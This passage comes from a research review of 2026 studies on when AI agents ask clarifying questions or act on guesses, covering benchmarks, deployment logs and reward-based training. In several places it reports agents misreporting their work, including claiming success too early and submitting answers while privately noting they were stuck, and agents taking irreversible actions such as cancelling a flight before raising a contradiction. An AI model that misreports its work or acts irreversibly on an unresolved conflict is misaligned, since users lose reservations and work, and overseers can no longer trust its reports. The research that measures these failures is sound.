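The agents that asked got no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much a reply would have helped. They replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing rules. The estimates imply that agents asked in very roughly 30% of the runs with a missing goal and 4% of those with missing rules.

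This fits a pattern in several of the other experiments, where agents ask when they are stuck rather than when they are likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues' agents asked more when they had no obvious next step. Ji and colleagues' agents asked more as the target became vaguer, because they could see several branches or files and had to pick one. But they asked hardly any extra questions when warned that the system was live. In terms of the ask-or-act rule, these agents respond to some signs of a low p and hardly at all to a high L.

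The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates when the instructions were complete, but the lowest average success rates across the six incomplete versions.

The other October study, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested agents that search the web and write long reports. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected researchers' real queries to see what people tend to leave out, then removed the same kinds of detail from the queries in three existing benchmarks. When they removed all the detail they could, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification on 12.6% to 18.1% of queries, depending on the benchmark. Two smaller agents trained for this kind of research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked on 2% or less.

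In most runs (between 54.7% and 74.3% for GPT-5.4), neither the agent's reasoning nor its report showed any sign of noticing the gap in its instructions. Agents in realistic tasks therefore often seem to miss the problem altogether, so deciding to ask isn't the only weak step. An agent could, however, notice a gap without mentioning it in either its reasoning or its report.

The resulting reports were well sourced but answered a different question. One original query was about using a drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the surgery was left out, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across all the queries, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user would not have found the problem by checking the sources.

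### Why agents guess

One common explanation for why agents fail to ask is that language models learn by imitating answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) states that training mainly teaches models to answer questions, not to work out when to ask them. Wang and colleagues say that models invent values in tool calls because they are trained to predict the next token.

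The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned seven open models on recordings of completed tasks and tracked attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input. As training continued, the models generally paid less attention to the task description and more to what was currently in front of them. The researchers then replaced the task with one that the next recorded action didn't suit. The longer a model had trained, the more often it took the recorded action anyway. One model, holding a phone beside a drawer, correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe but then put the phone in the drawer.

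In a recording, the next action usually follows from the last few, so a learner can often predict it without using the task description. The demonstrator also knew the task and had no reason to ask about it. An agent trained on such recordings therefore lacks examples of asking, just as a driving model trained by imitation may lack examples of a car with two wheels off the road. Wen and colleagues point out that recordings of long research tasks with well-timed questions are hard to obtain.

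But Liu and colleagues measured how much models use the task description, not whether they ask questions. They saw the same changes in a model trained by reinforcement learning, so imitation may not be the only training that causes them.

Su and Cardie put more weight on rewards. Developers train models to produce responses that people rate as helpful, and if raters prefer answers over clarifying questions, models learn not to ask. This would explain why a model can recognize ambiguity without mentioning it, but Su and Cardie didn't train models with different rewards to test this. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with the idea, since the two agents trained specifically to produce research reports asked much less than GPT-5.4. But those agents are also far smaller, which could instead explain the difference.

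Benchmarks may add to the problem. *ClarEval* argues that coding tests encourage models to guess because they score only the finished code. GPT-4o guessed correctly on 8.94% of the unclear problems, but would have scored zero by asking. Even in *AM-Bench*, a run that stops to ask counts as unfinished. A developer who chose models by such scores would favor those that guess. It is unknown how much this has shaped actual models, and the effect would be hard to separate from that of rewards, since developers can use the same kinds of test in training.

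The agent's setup is the best-tested influence on whether it asks. In *Ambig-SWE*, changing the prompt cut the share of shortened issues that Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about from 81% to 9%. Ji and colleagues ran the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, in two harnesses, and it asked in 10.5% of runs in one and 31.8% in the other. They suspect that the second harness has a built-in way to ask the user questions. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions under one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three. Training can't explain these differences, because each comparison uses the same model.

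In Ji and colleagues' test, how often an agent asked depended more on the model than on the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs under one harness and 44.5% under another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Better prompts don't always help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. None of the three prompts in *Ambig-SWE* got Qwen 3 Coder to ask anything.

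## Unneeded questions, bad timing and the cost to users

An agent that asks about every task, as Llama 3.1 nearly did under one prompt in *Ambig-SWE*, catches every gap in its instructions, but its users may soon stop answering. Counting the agent's questions, or the gaps it catches, doesn't measure whether users keep answering.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of an agent's questions that were needed, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asked about. Suppose 20 tasks out of 100 lack a detail that the agent can't guess, and two agents each ask about 20 tasks. The first asks about 16 incomplete tasks and 4 complete ones. The second picks tasks at random, so it asks about 4 incomplete tasks and 16 complete ones. The table shows each agent's total cost to the user, counting 2 for each question and 10 for the mistake that follows each missed gap.

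| Agent | Questions | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks mostly where needed | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 80 |
| Asks at random | 20 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 200 |
| Always asks | 100 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Never asks | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 | 200 |

The agent that asks at random does no better than the one that never asks. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low, but it doesn't account for the penalties for questions and mistakes. If the penalty for a mistake is 100 instead of 10, the first agent's total penalty rises to 440, while the total for always asking stays at 200. The first agent still has the higher F1, so F1 can't replace the ask-or-act rule.

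### Gaps that appear during the work

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) scored agents on both precision and recall. They started from 300 tasks that leading models could mostly do with full information. Half were changes to real software, and half were questions to turn into database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task by removing facts, making facts ambiguous or adding contradictions. One question refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

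The agent can't look up or guess the missing facts, and it usually can't tell that they are missing until it starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 63% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

Agents could ask a simulated human questions. A language model compared each question with the list of gaps and returned the matching fact, or the words "irrelevant question" if nothing matched. An agent that asks 50 questions and fills four of five gaps has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an F1 of 14.5%. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three runs.

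| | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| **Software** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
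| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

The drops are steep partly because an agent must fill every gap to solve a task. If a task has four independent gaps and an agent asks about 62% of gaps, it would find all four in about 15% of runs, and in at least one of three independent runs about 38% of the time. The match with Claude's score is partly luck, but the calculation shows how moderate recall can produce a very low success rate.

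The models also failed in different ways. Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, for example by calling the right tool with the wrong values, and having someone to ask made little difference. Claude often noticed a problem but didn't resolve it. In 45% of what the classifier labeled alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Gemini found many of the gaps in the database tasks but often asked questions that were too broad.

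Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' online leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a score of 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. The scores are unlabeled but are probably the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the same leaderboard, compared with a combined 24% in the original results, so the setup may have changed. The newer models' lead of about 40 points over Opus 4.6 still suggests a large improvement, since agents could almost never solve these tasks without asking.

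However, the prompt instructs agents to ask an available, knowledgeable person when they can't resolve something themselves. Every task's instructions also have gaps. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent would avoid unneeded questions when the instructions are complete.

### Acting when nothing is wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the second task differs from the first by one change to the instruction, the tools or the data, which makes it wrong to go ahead. In one pair, an agent must write a briefing from a policy document after checking that the approved version is from 2024. In the second task, the file gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives it as 2025.

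An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first version and holds back in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%.

The models reached these similar scores in different ways. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and held back in 65.4% of the tasks where it shouldn't. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). On average, the models got 80.6% right when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. Succeeding at one version of a task didn't make a model more likely to succeed at the other.

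The kind of problem mattered more than when it became visible. The models averaged 67% of pairs correct when they lacked a necessary tool, their best result, and 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted, their worst. They held back no more often when the task would change something than when it only required a report. This matches the earlier finding that coding agents hardly respond to how much damage a mistake could do.

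In the most dangerous failures, the agent acted first and objected afterwards. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Such failures made up only 2.6% of runs in which the agent should have held back, but asking after the cancellation can't restore the reservation.

Liu and colleagues count a refusal the same as a clarifying question, so their results measure caution in general, not only asking. A user who only forgot to give a date may find a refusal much less helpful than a question.

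### How much success answers restore

A relevant question doesn't always improve the result, because an agent can often work out the missing detail itself. To identify such cases, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from long tasks and tested whether agents needed it. The tasks came from three benchmarks, covering office work in a simulated company, software changes and the use of online tools.

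Pu and colleagues used a language model to remove one or two pieces of information from each task's instructions, such as the goal, a constraint, an input (such as which file to use) or context. Agents then tried each shortened task several times. Of the 285 tasks the researchers kept, 121 failed on every attempt, 94 had mixed results, and 70 had gaps that the agents reliably filled in themselves. In about a quarter of the tasks, therefore, it wasn't worth asking the user for the missing information.

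The table shows the results for the online-tool tasks. Success again means solving the task in at least one of three runs. Three models score 100% with full instructions because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that those models could solve.

| Model | Full instruction | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed | Runs with a question | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
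| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The answers restored between 43% and 67% of the lost success. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

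Asking rarely isn't always better. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, well below the 96% it reached with full instructions. In the simulated office, where agents often failed even with full instructions, questions raised each model's success rate by only 4 to 7 points.

Pu and colleagues then varied how burdensome a question seemed by changing what the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The table shows how many questions it asked in 300 runs and how much the answers raised the average share of each task completed.

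| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting to answer questions, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Extra questions helped less as the agent asked more of them. When the prompt said nothing about the user, the agent asked 62 more questions and scored 6.6 points higher than when it said the user was busy, a gain of about 0.11 points per extra question. When the prompt said the user was waiting, the agent asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points, about 0.03 per question. Whether those 80 were worthwhile depends on the value of the user's time, which the experiment didn't measure. Only the wording of the prompt discouraged questions, and the agent faced no penalty for asking them.

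Still, the wording had an effect, whereas the stated price of a question had none in Pathak and Krishna's robot-repair test. Sonnet 4.5 also adjusted to the task, asking 0.99 questions per run when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when the agents could fill in the detail and the user was busy.

Pu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on the office tasks with different prompts. Prompts that had it plan first or review its own attempts helped slightly when a task lacked an essential detail, but a simpler prompt solved more tasks overall. The agent asked the most questions when it had to write a plan first, perhaps because planning made missing details easier to notice.

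### When an answer comes too late

Suppose an agent preparing a quarterly report spends 30 steps building a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at step two would have saved most of that work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value as an agent gets further into a task.

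They took 84 of the shortened *LHAW* tasks and prevented the agents from asking questions. Instead, a message supplied the missing information at a fixed point, such as after 10% or 50% of the steps that a fully informed agent would need. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three runs.

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
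|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools: goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Online tools: input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Software: goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Software: constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Software: input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the online-tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% and all of it by 70%. Information about inputs helped less at first and lost its value more gradually, perhaps because the agent could find some of it while exploring. In this benchmark's constraint tasks, agents did equally badly with and without the constraint, so the results provide no evidence about timing. There were too few tasks with missing context to draw conclusions.

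In the software tasks, by contrast, each kind of answer was better than none, even at the 90% point. Gulati and colleagues' summary says that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but their figures show this clearly only for inputs in the online-tool tasks. The results likely differ because an agent can rewrite code when it learns more, while a wrong start in a short online task uses up most of the available steps. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

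Waiting also wastes work, even when the task can still succeed. In the office tasks, an agent given the information 10% of the way through had not yet taken any steps that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken. By 90%, about 22% of its steps were ones a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken, although some may have been useful exploration.

Gulati and colleagues ran 100 sessions with each of three models on the office tasks to see when the models would ask questions on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking that far in would be late for a question about the goal of an online-tool task. In the office tasks, timing made little measurable difference because agents seldom succeeded even with full information.

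These asking rates can vary for the same model. Pu and colleagues found that on tasks from the same office benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%.

### Questions from deployed agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

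When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request only 13% of the time. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Other reasons included asking for test results, passwords or approval. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so stopping to ask more often on complex tasks is only weak evidence of good judgment.

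In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. It asked much less often than in Anthropic's data, which surprised the researchers. They seem to have counted only questions asked through Claude Code's built-in question tool, which would miss any it wrote as ordinary text. The two datasets also cover different groups of users.

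Users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts, but this doesn't mean that the agent should have asked a question each time. Some of these messages reported bugs, and people often decide what they want only after seeing a first version.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In about 12% of these, the agent had misread a request that left out something important. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. A clarifying question might have prevented many of these mistakes.

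The logs also contain the opposite complaint, that some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them, sometimes repeatedly, to stop. Tang and colleagues count this as breaking an explicit instruction, the most common type of failure, but they don't report how many cases involved unwanted questions. The data also wouldn't include developers who were annoyed by a question but answered it without complaining.

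### What simulated users leave out

None of these studies measures how many questions a user will tolerate. Gulati and colleagues cite two older studies of interruption. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that people's performance on a task depends on when someone interrupts them, and Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured the burden of recovering from interruptions. In the robot-fleet study, repeated requests also frustrated people. *CONTRA* (2026), a method that has coding agents ask only about choices that change what a program does, leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work.

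Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by simulating the user. The simulated human in HiL-Bench has the correct answer to every registered gap and gives it immediately. A real user may be asleep, in a meeting or unsure of the answer, and some replies will be wrong. If the reply takes two hours, the agent either waits or continues on a guess and may have to undo the work.

Simulated users also don't have to stop what they are doing. Suppose a person takes one minute to answer a question and another ten to return to their own work. Three questions at different times would take up 33 minutes, while three in one message would take up 13. Yet Pu and colleagues' automatic judge treated combining several questions as a fault. Some gaps become visible only during the work, so an agent can't always ask everything at once. It could read the files first and then send its questions together, before making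 any changes.

In one respect, simulated users may make questions look less useful than they are. HiL-Bench's simulated human answers "irrelevant question" to any question outside its list of gaps, even a sensible one. A real person might answer it, or realize from it that they had forgotten to mention something else.

### Stating an assumption instead

An agent that isn't sure what the user wants can go ahead and report its assumption instead of asking a question or guessing silently. For example, it can say, "I used fiscal quarters." The user only has to respond if the assumption is wrong.

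Suppose again that the agent's guess has a 70% chance of being right, a question costs 2 and an uncorrected mistake costs 10. Reading the assumption costs the user 0.5, and redoing the work after a correction costs 3. If the user catches 90% of wrong assumptions, the expected cost is

0.5 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10) = 1.61.

This is better than asking, which costs 2, or guessing silently, which costs 3. If the user catches only half of the wrong assumptions, the cost rises to 2.45 and asking is better. If the action can't be undone, noticing the mistake doesn't help, and the cost is 3.5.

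Data from deployed agents suggest that most mistakes can be corrected. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the episodes they studied made extra work for developers or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage to a system. But in 91% of the cases with a fix recorded in the log, the developer had to point out the problem first.

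People sometimes use a stated plan to correct an agent in time. Claude Code has a mode in which it presents a plan before changing any files. Baumann and colleagues found that the step that ends this planning made up only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls but was the last step before 14.7% of user interruptions. It is therefore more useful for an agent to state an assumption about the goal in a plan at the start than in a report at the end, when the rest of its work already depends on that assumption.

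An agent also can't report an assumption it doesn't know it is making, which seems to have been the usual problem in Wen and colleagues' study. And users can't always rely on what an agent does report, since agents misdescribed their own work in 22.6% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, often by claiming success too early.

*LHAW* shows that assumptions can reduce how much of a task an agent completes when nobody corrects them. Sonnet 4.5 completed less of each task when the prompt described a very busy user and told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details than when the prompt said nothing about the user. The user couldn't correct the assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work if someone checked them.

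When an assumption would be risky, an agent can often start with steps that are easy to undo. It can save an email as a draft, work on a copy of a database or look for another flight before canceling the first. The agent may find the answer to its question this way, and if it doesn't, the user can still choose. But the agent has to recognize which steps are reversible, and the AgentAbstain results give little reason to rely on agents to do so.

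## Training language models to ask

Developers can try to make an agent ask better questions by training its model or by changing its prompt or the software around it. Prompt and software changes are cheaper than training and work with models that only their maker can train.

### A better prompt or a second agent

Wang and colleagues, who built Noisy ToolBench, proposed a prompt called Ask-when-Needed, which has the model check the user's instruction for flaws before calling a function and question the user if it finds one. This check is fairly easy for a request like the alarm with no time, because the function's definition lists the values it needs. Most requests have no such list, so the agent has to judge what is missing. Matsnev's prompt guides that judgment by having the model consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has a particular one in mind.

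In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster used a separate agent to decide when to ask for clarification. The main agent explores and edits the code, while an "intent agent" follows the history of that work and looks for missing information. They tested the pair on a version of SWE-bench Verified with underspecified issues. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

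*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, gives 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask and 70.4% for one with full instructions. Accounts of the study disagree about the 70.4% figure, which may belong to a version that had to ask questions before starting work, but Edwards and Schuster describe the pair as closing the gap to agents with full instructions.

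The pair also seems to have asked about the right tasks. It asked questions on 68.8% of them, about three per task. On the rest, it solved 76.9% and the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%, so not asking did almost no harm there. On the tasks where the pair did ask, it solved 66%, while the overall scores imply that the agent that couldn't ask solved only about 44%.

Asking more didn't help further. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions on about 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, but it also solved 69.4% overall. Adding the second agent also led to earlier questions. With Claude, the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, while the pair asked 85% in the early and middle stages.

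These scores are dated, since the best agents solved 97% of the original SWE-bench Verified tasks by September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). A test in *CONTRA* suggests that the second agent may help newer models less. The test used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a list of the questions an agent ought to ask. On average, the two-agent design caught slightly more gaps than a plain prompt (24% recall versus 19%), but a larger share of its questions were unneeded (33% precision versus 42%). These tasks only required writing a program from a description, so the second agent probably had less to monitor than it would in a real codebase.

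### Simulating the answers

An agent that has decided to ask still has to choose a question. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, suspected that language models are better at producing solutions than at thinking of good questions. Their method therefore uses solutions to compare questions:

1. The model writes a varied set of candidate solutions that all fit the request.
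2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, it works out what the answer would be if each candidate solution were the one the user wanted.
4. It asks the question whose answers divide the candidates most evenly.
5. It adds the user's reply to the request and starts again.

A question's score is the entropy of its possible answers, where each answer's probability is the share of candidates that imply it. One of the paper's examples is a request for a program that removes "all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Given the list [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the program could return [3] or [4, 3, 5], depending on whether the user wants to keep one copy of each repeated number. Suppose five of ten candidate programs return [3] and the other five return [4, 3, 5]. Asking the user for the right output on this list scores 1 bit. Asking about [1, 2, 3] scores 0, because every candidate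 returns that list unchanged.

Entropy failed as a score in the tow truck example because the driver's choices were random. Here each candidate implies one definite answer, so the entropy equals the expected information gain. The two differ again if the user answers wrongly or doesn't know the answer, but the method ignores both possibilities.

The score also treats all the candidates as equally likely, because a language model's own probabilities reflect what people usually want, and this user may want something else. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared equal weights with the model's own probabilities in a game where the model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. They scored its final list of guesses from 0 (the animal wasn't listed) to 10 (the animal was at the top). GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 6.2 with equal weights and 4.1 with its own probabilities. When it simply asked whatever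 question it thought best, it averaged 4.9.

In programming tasks, the model asked the user to confirm or reject test cases. After four of these questions, 85.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs were correct on a set of simple problems, compared with 70.8% when the model picked the test cases without simulating answers. For the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 81.5% and 79.6%. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that better models benefit less. But on harder, competition-level problems, GPT-4o-mini gained more (62.9% to 75.3%) than GPT-3.5-turbo (62.4% to 71.3%). The benefit may therefore depend on how hard the problem is for the model.

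The correct program supplied all the answers in these tests, so the simulated user was never wrong. Some of the improvement may also have come from seeing worked examples, which can help a model even when the request is clear. The method doesn't determine whether to ask or when to stop. It also takes a lot of computing. In the guessing game, choosing one question meant simulating 100 answers, one for each combination of five candidate questions and 20 animals.

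### Questions that would change the program

Candidate solutions can also disagree because some contain mistakes. If one of ten programs has a bug, a question about the input that triggers the bug looks informative even if the user's request was clear. In the *CONTRA* test, an earlier method that asks when sampled programs disagree had an average precision of 17%.

CONTRA checks each question separately. It first drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It counts an output only if at least two of an answer's three programs produce it, which filters out most one-off bugs. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. The agent then asks up to five of the kept questions,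 stopping early if a reply makes the rest unnecessary.

This raised average precision to 45% and recall to 38%, the best of the four methods tested. In a separate analysis with GPT-5-mini, the filter that mattered most was the check for questions the request already answered. Without it, precision fell from 36% to 26%. Running the programs also raised precision, but it removed some good questions and lowered recall from 39% to 35%. Even with all the checks, agents missed most of the listed gaps.

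When an agent calls tools, the unknowns are easier to list. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues track uncertainty over the possible values of each tool's inputs. They distinguish what the user hasn't specified from what the model is unsure how to predict, since only the user can supply the first.

### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

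All this simulation has to happen again for every question. A trained model can learn in advance which questions tend to be useful.

The most direct way to train a language model to ask questions would be to have it imitate people who ask them. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) examined this approach in a game where one player recreates a picture from another's instructions. It concluded that human players' decisions to ask may not be the best guide for a model, which should ask when it is itself uncertain. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) instead trains one model to recognize unclear coding requests and another to write the questions. Other researchers let the model try questions and reward the good ones, which requires a way to measure how good a question is. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train a model to ask about software tasks. *CONTRA* describes the rewarded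 qualities as relevance to the task and whether the user can answer.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues reward a question by how much the reply helps a model predict the user's true goal. The goal G is a written description of L tokens, g₁ to g_L. If x is the conversation so far, Q the question and A the reply, the reward is

R = (1/L) Σ_j log P(g_j | x, Q, A, g_<j) − (1/L) Σ_j log P(g_j | x, g_<j).

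The first term is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the goal's tokens given the question and reply, and the second is the same average without them. The symbol g_<j stands for the tokens before g_j. If the agent doesn't ask, the two terms are equal and the reward is 0.

In one example from the paper, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for gray leather ones and pay with a particular gift card, but hasn't mentioned the card. Before the agent asks anything, the average log-probability of the tokens in the goal is −3.26. Asking how the customer wants to pay reveals the card number and raises the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. The typical probability of each token almost doubles, from 3.8% to 7.3%. If the agent only asks the customer to confirm the exchange, the average drops to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05, so it would have been better to ask nothing.

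Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a clarifier that works alongside a separate customer-service agent. The tasks come from τ-Bench, a benchmark where agents use tools to help simulated customers. After each tool use, the clarifier reads the conversation and either stays silent or asks the customer a question. During training, it generates several responses to the same conversation, and a simulated customer answers each question. The algorithm then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

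The table shows how many tasks an agent based on Qwen3-8B completed with different clarifiers. Training used only retail tasks, so the airline tasks were new to the clarifier.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Clarifier turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's rating of each question | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
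| Trained on the first term of the reward only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the full reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer states the whole goal at once | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The trained clarifier asked far less than the untrained one and was more useful. But with it, the agent completed only about two more of the 115 retail tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks than it did with no clarifier. There was little room for a larger gain, because questions could not have fixed most of the agent's failures. Even when customers stated everything at once, it completed only 18% of their tasks on average.

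The fourth row is puzzling because dropping the second term of the reward should matter only if it changes how silence is scored. The algorithm compares only questions that follow the same conversation, so the second term is the same for each of them and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the average. Some of the difference may be variation between training runs.

The design can also make a question come too late, because the clarifier gets its turn only after the agent has used a tool. In one airline case, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, and it was unclear whether the limit covered the upgrade alone or the total fare. The clarifier asked a sensible question about this, but the agent had already made the upgrade.

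### When to ask and how to ask

With a single reward for information, whether a model learns to ask depends partly on chance, because it gets no credit for questions it never tries. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li and colleagues therefore use separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, trains one model to both ask questions and give the final answer.

The reward for how to ask compares the log-probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply:

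gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it).

If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. A rise from 0.02 to 0.08 gives the same gain, although the right answer is still unlikely, because the gain depends only on the ratio. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3, so 1.39 becomes a reward of 0.42. It computes the probabilities with a fixed copy of the model. Deng and colleagues use the clarifier itself, which changes during training, so the same reply can receive a different reward later.

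The reward for when to ask depends on whether people have labeled the request as ambiguous:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

These numbers imply a threshold much like the one in the ask-or-act rule. If the model thinks a request has probability b of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3b − 0.3(1 − b) on average and not asking earns −0.3b, so asking is better when b is above one third. The training algorithm rescales rewards and adds a score for the final answer, so the model may learn a different threshold. The implied threshold is the same for every request, however serious a mistake would be.

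Li and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the simulated user. Their main test, PACIFIC, contains questions about companies' financial tables, roughly 16% of which are ambiguous. In one example, the user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount," but the table covered both 2018 and 2019. The untrained model asked for more context, the user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

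Prompting alone did badly across the benchmark. When the prompt told the 7-billion-parameter model to ask first, it questioned every request. When the prompt left the choice to the model, it asked about 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones, which is slightly worse than asking at random. Fine-tuning on about 1,300 example conversations improved the model's answers, but it never asked questions, and it learned to ask selectively only when trained with the rewards.

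The table shows what each reward contributed. The answer score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the right answer, with a maximum of 1.

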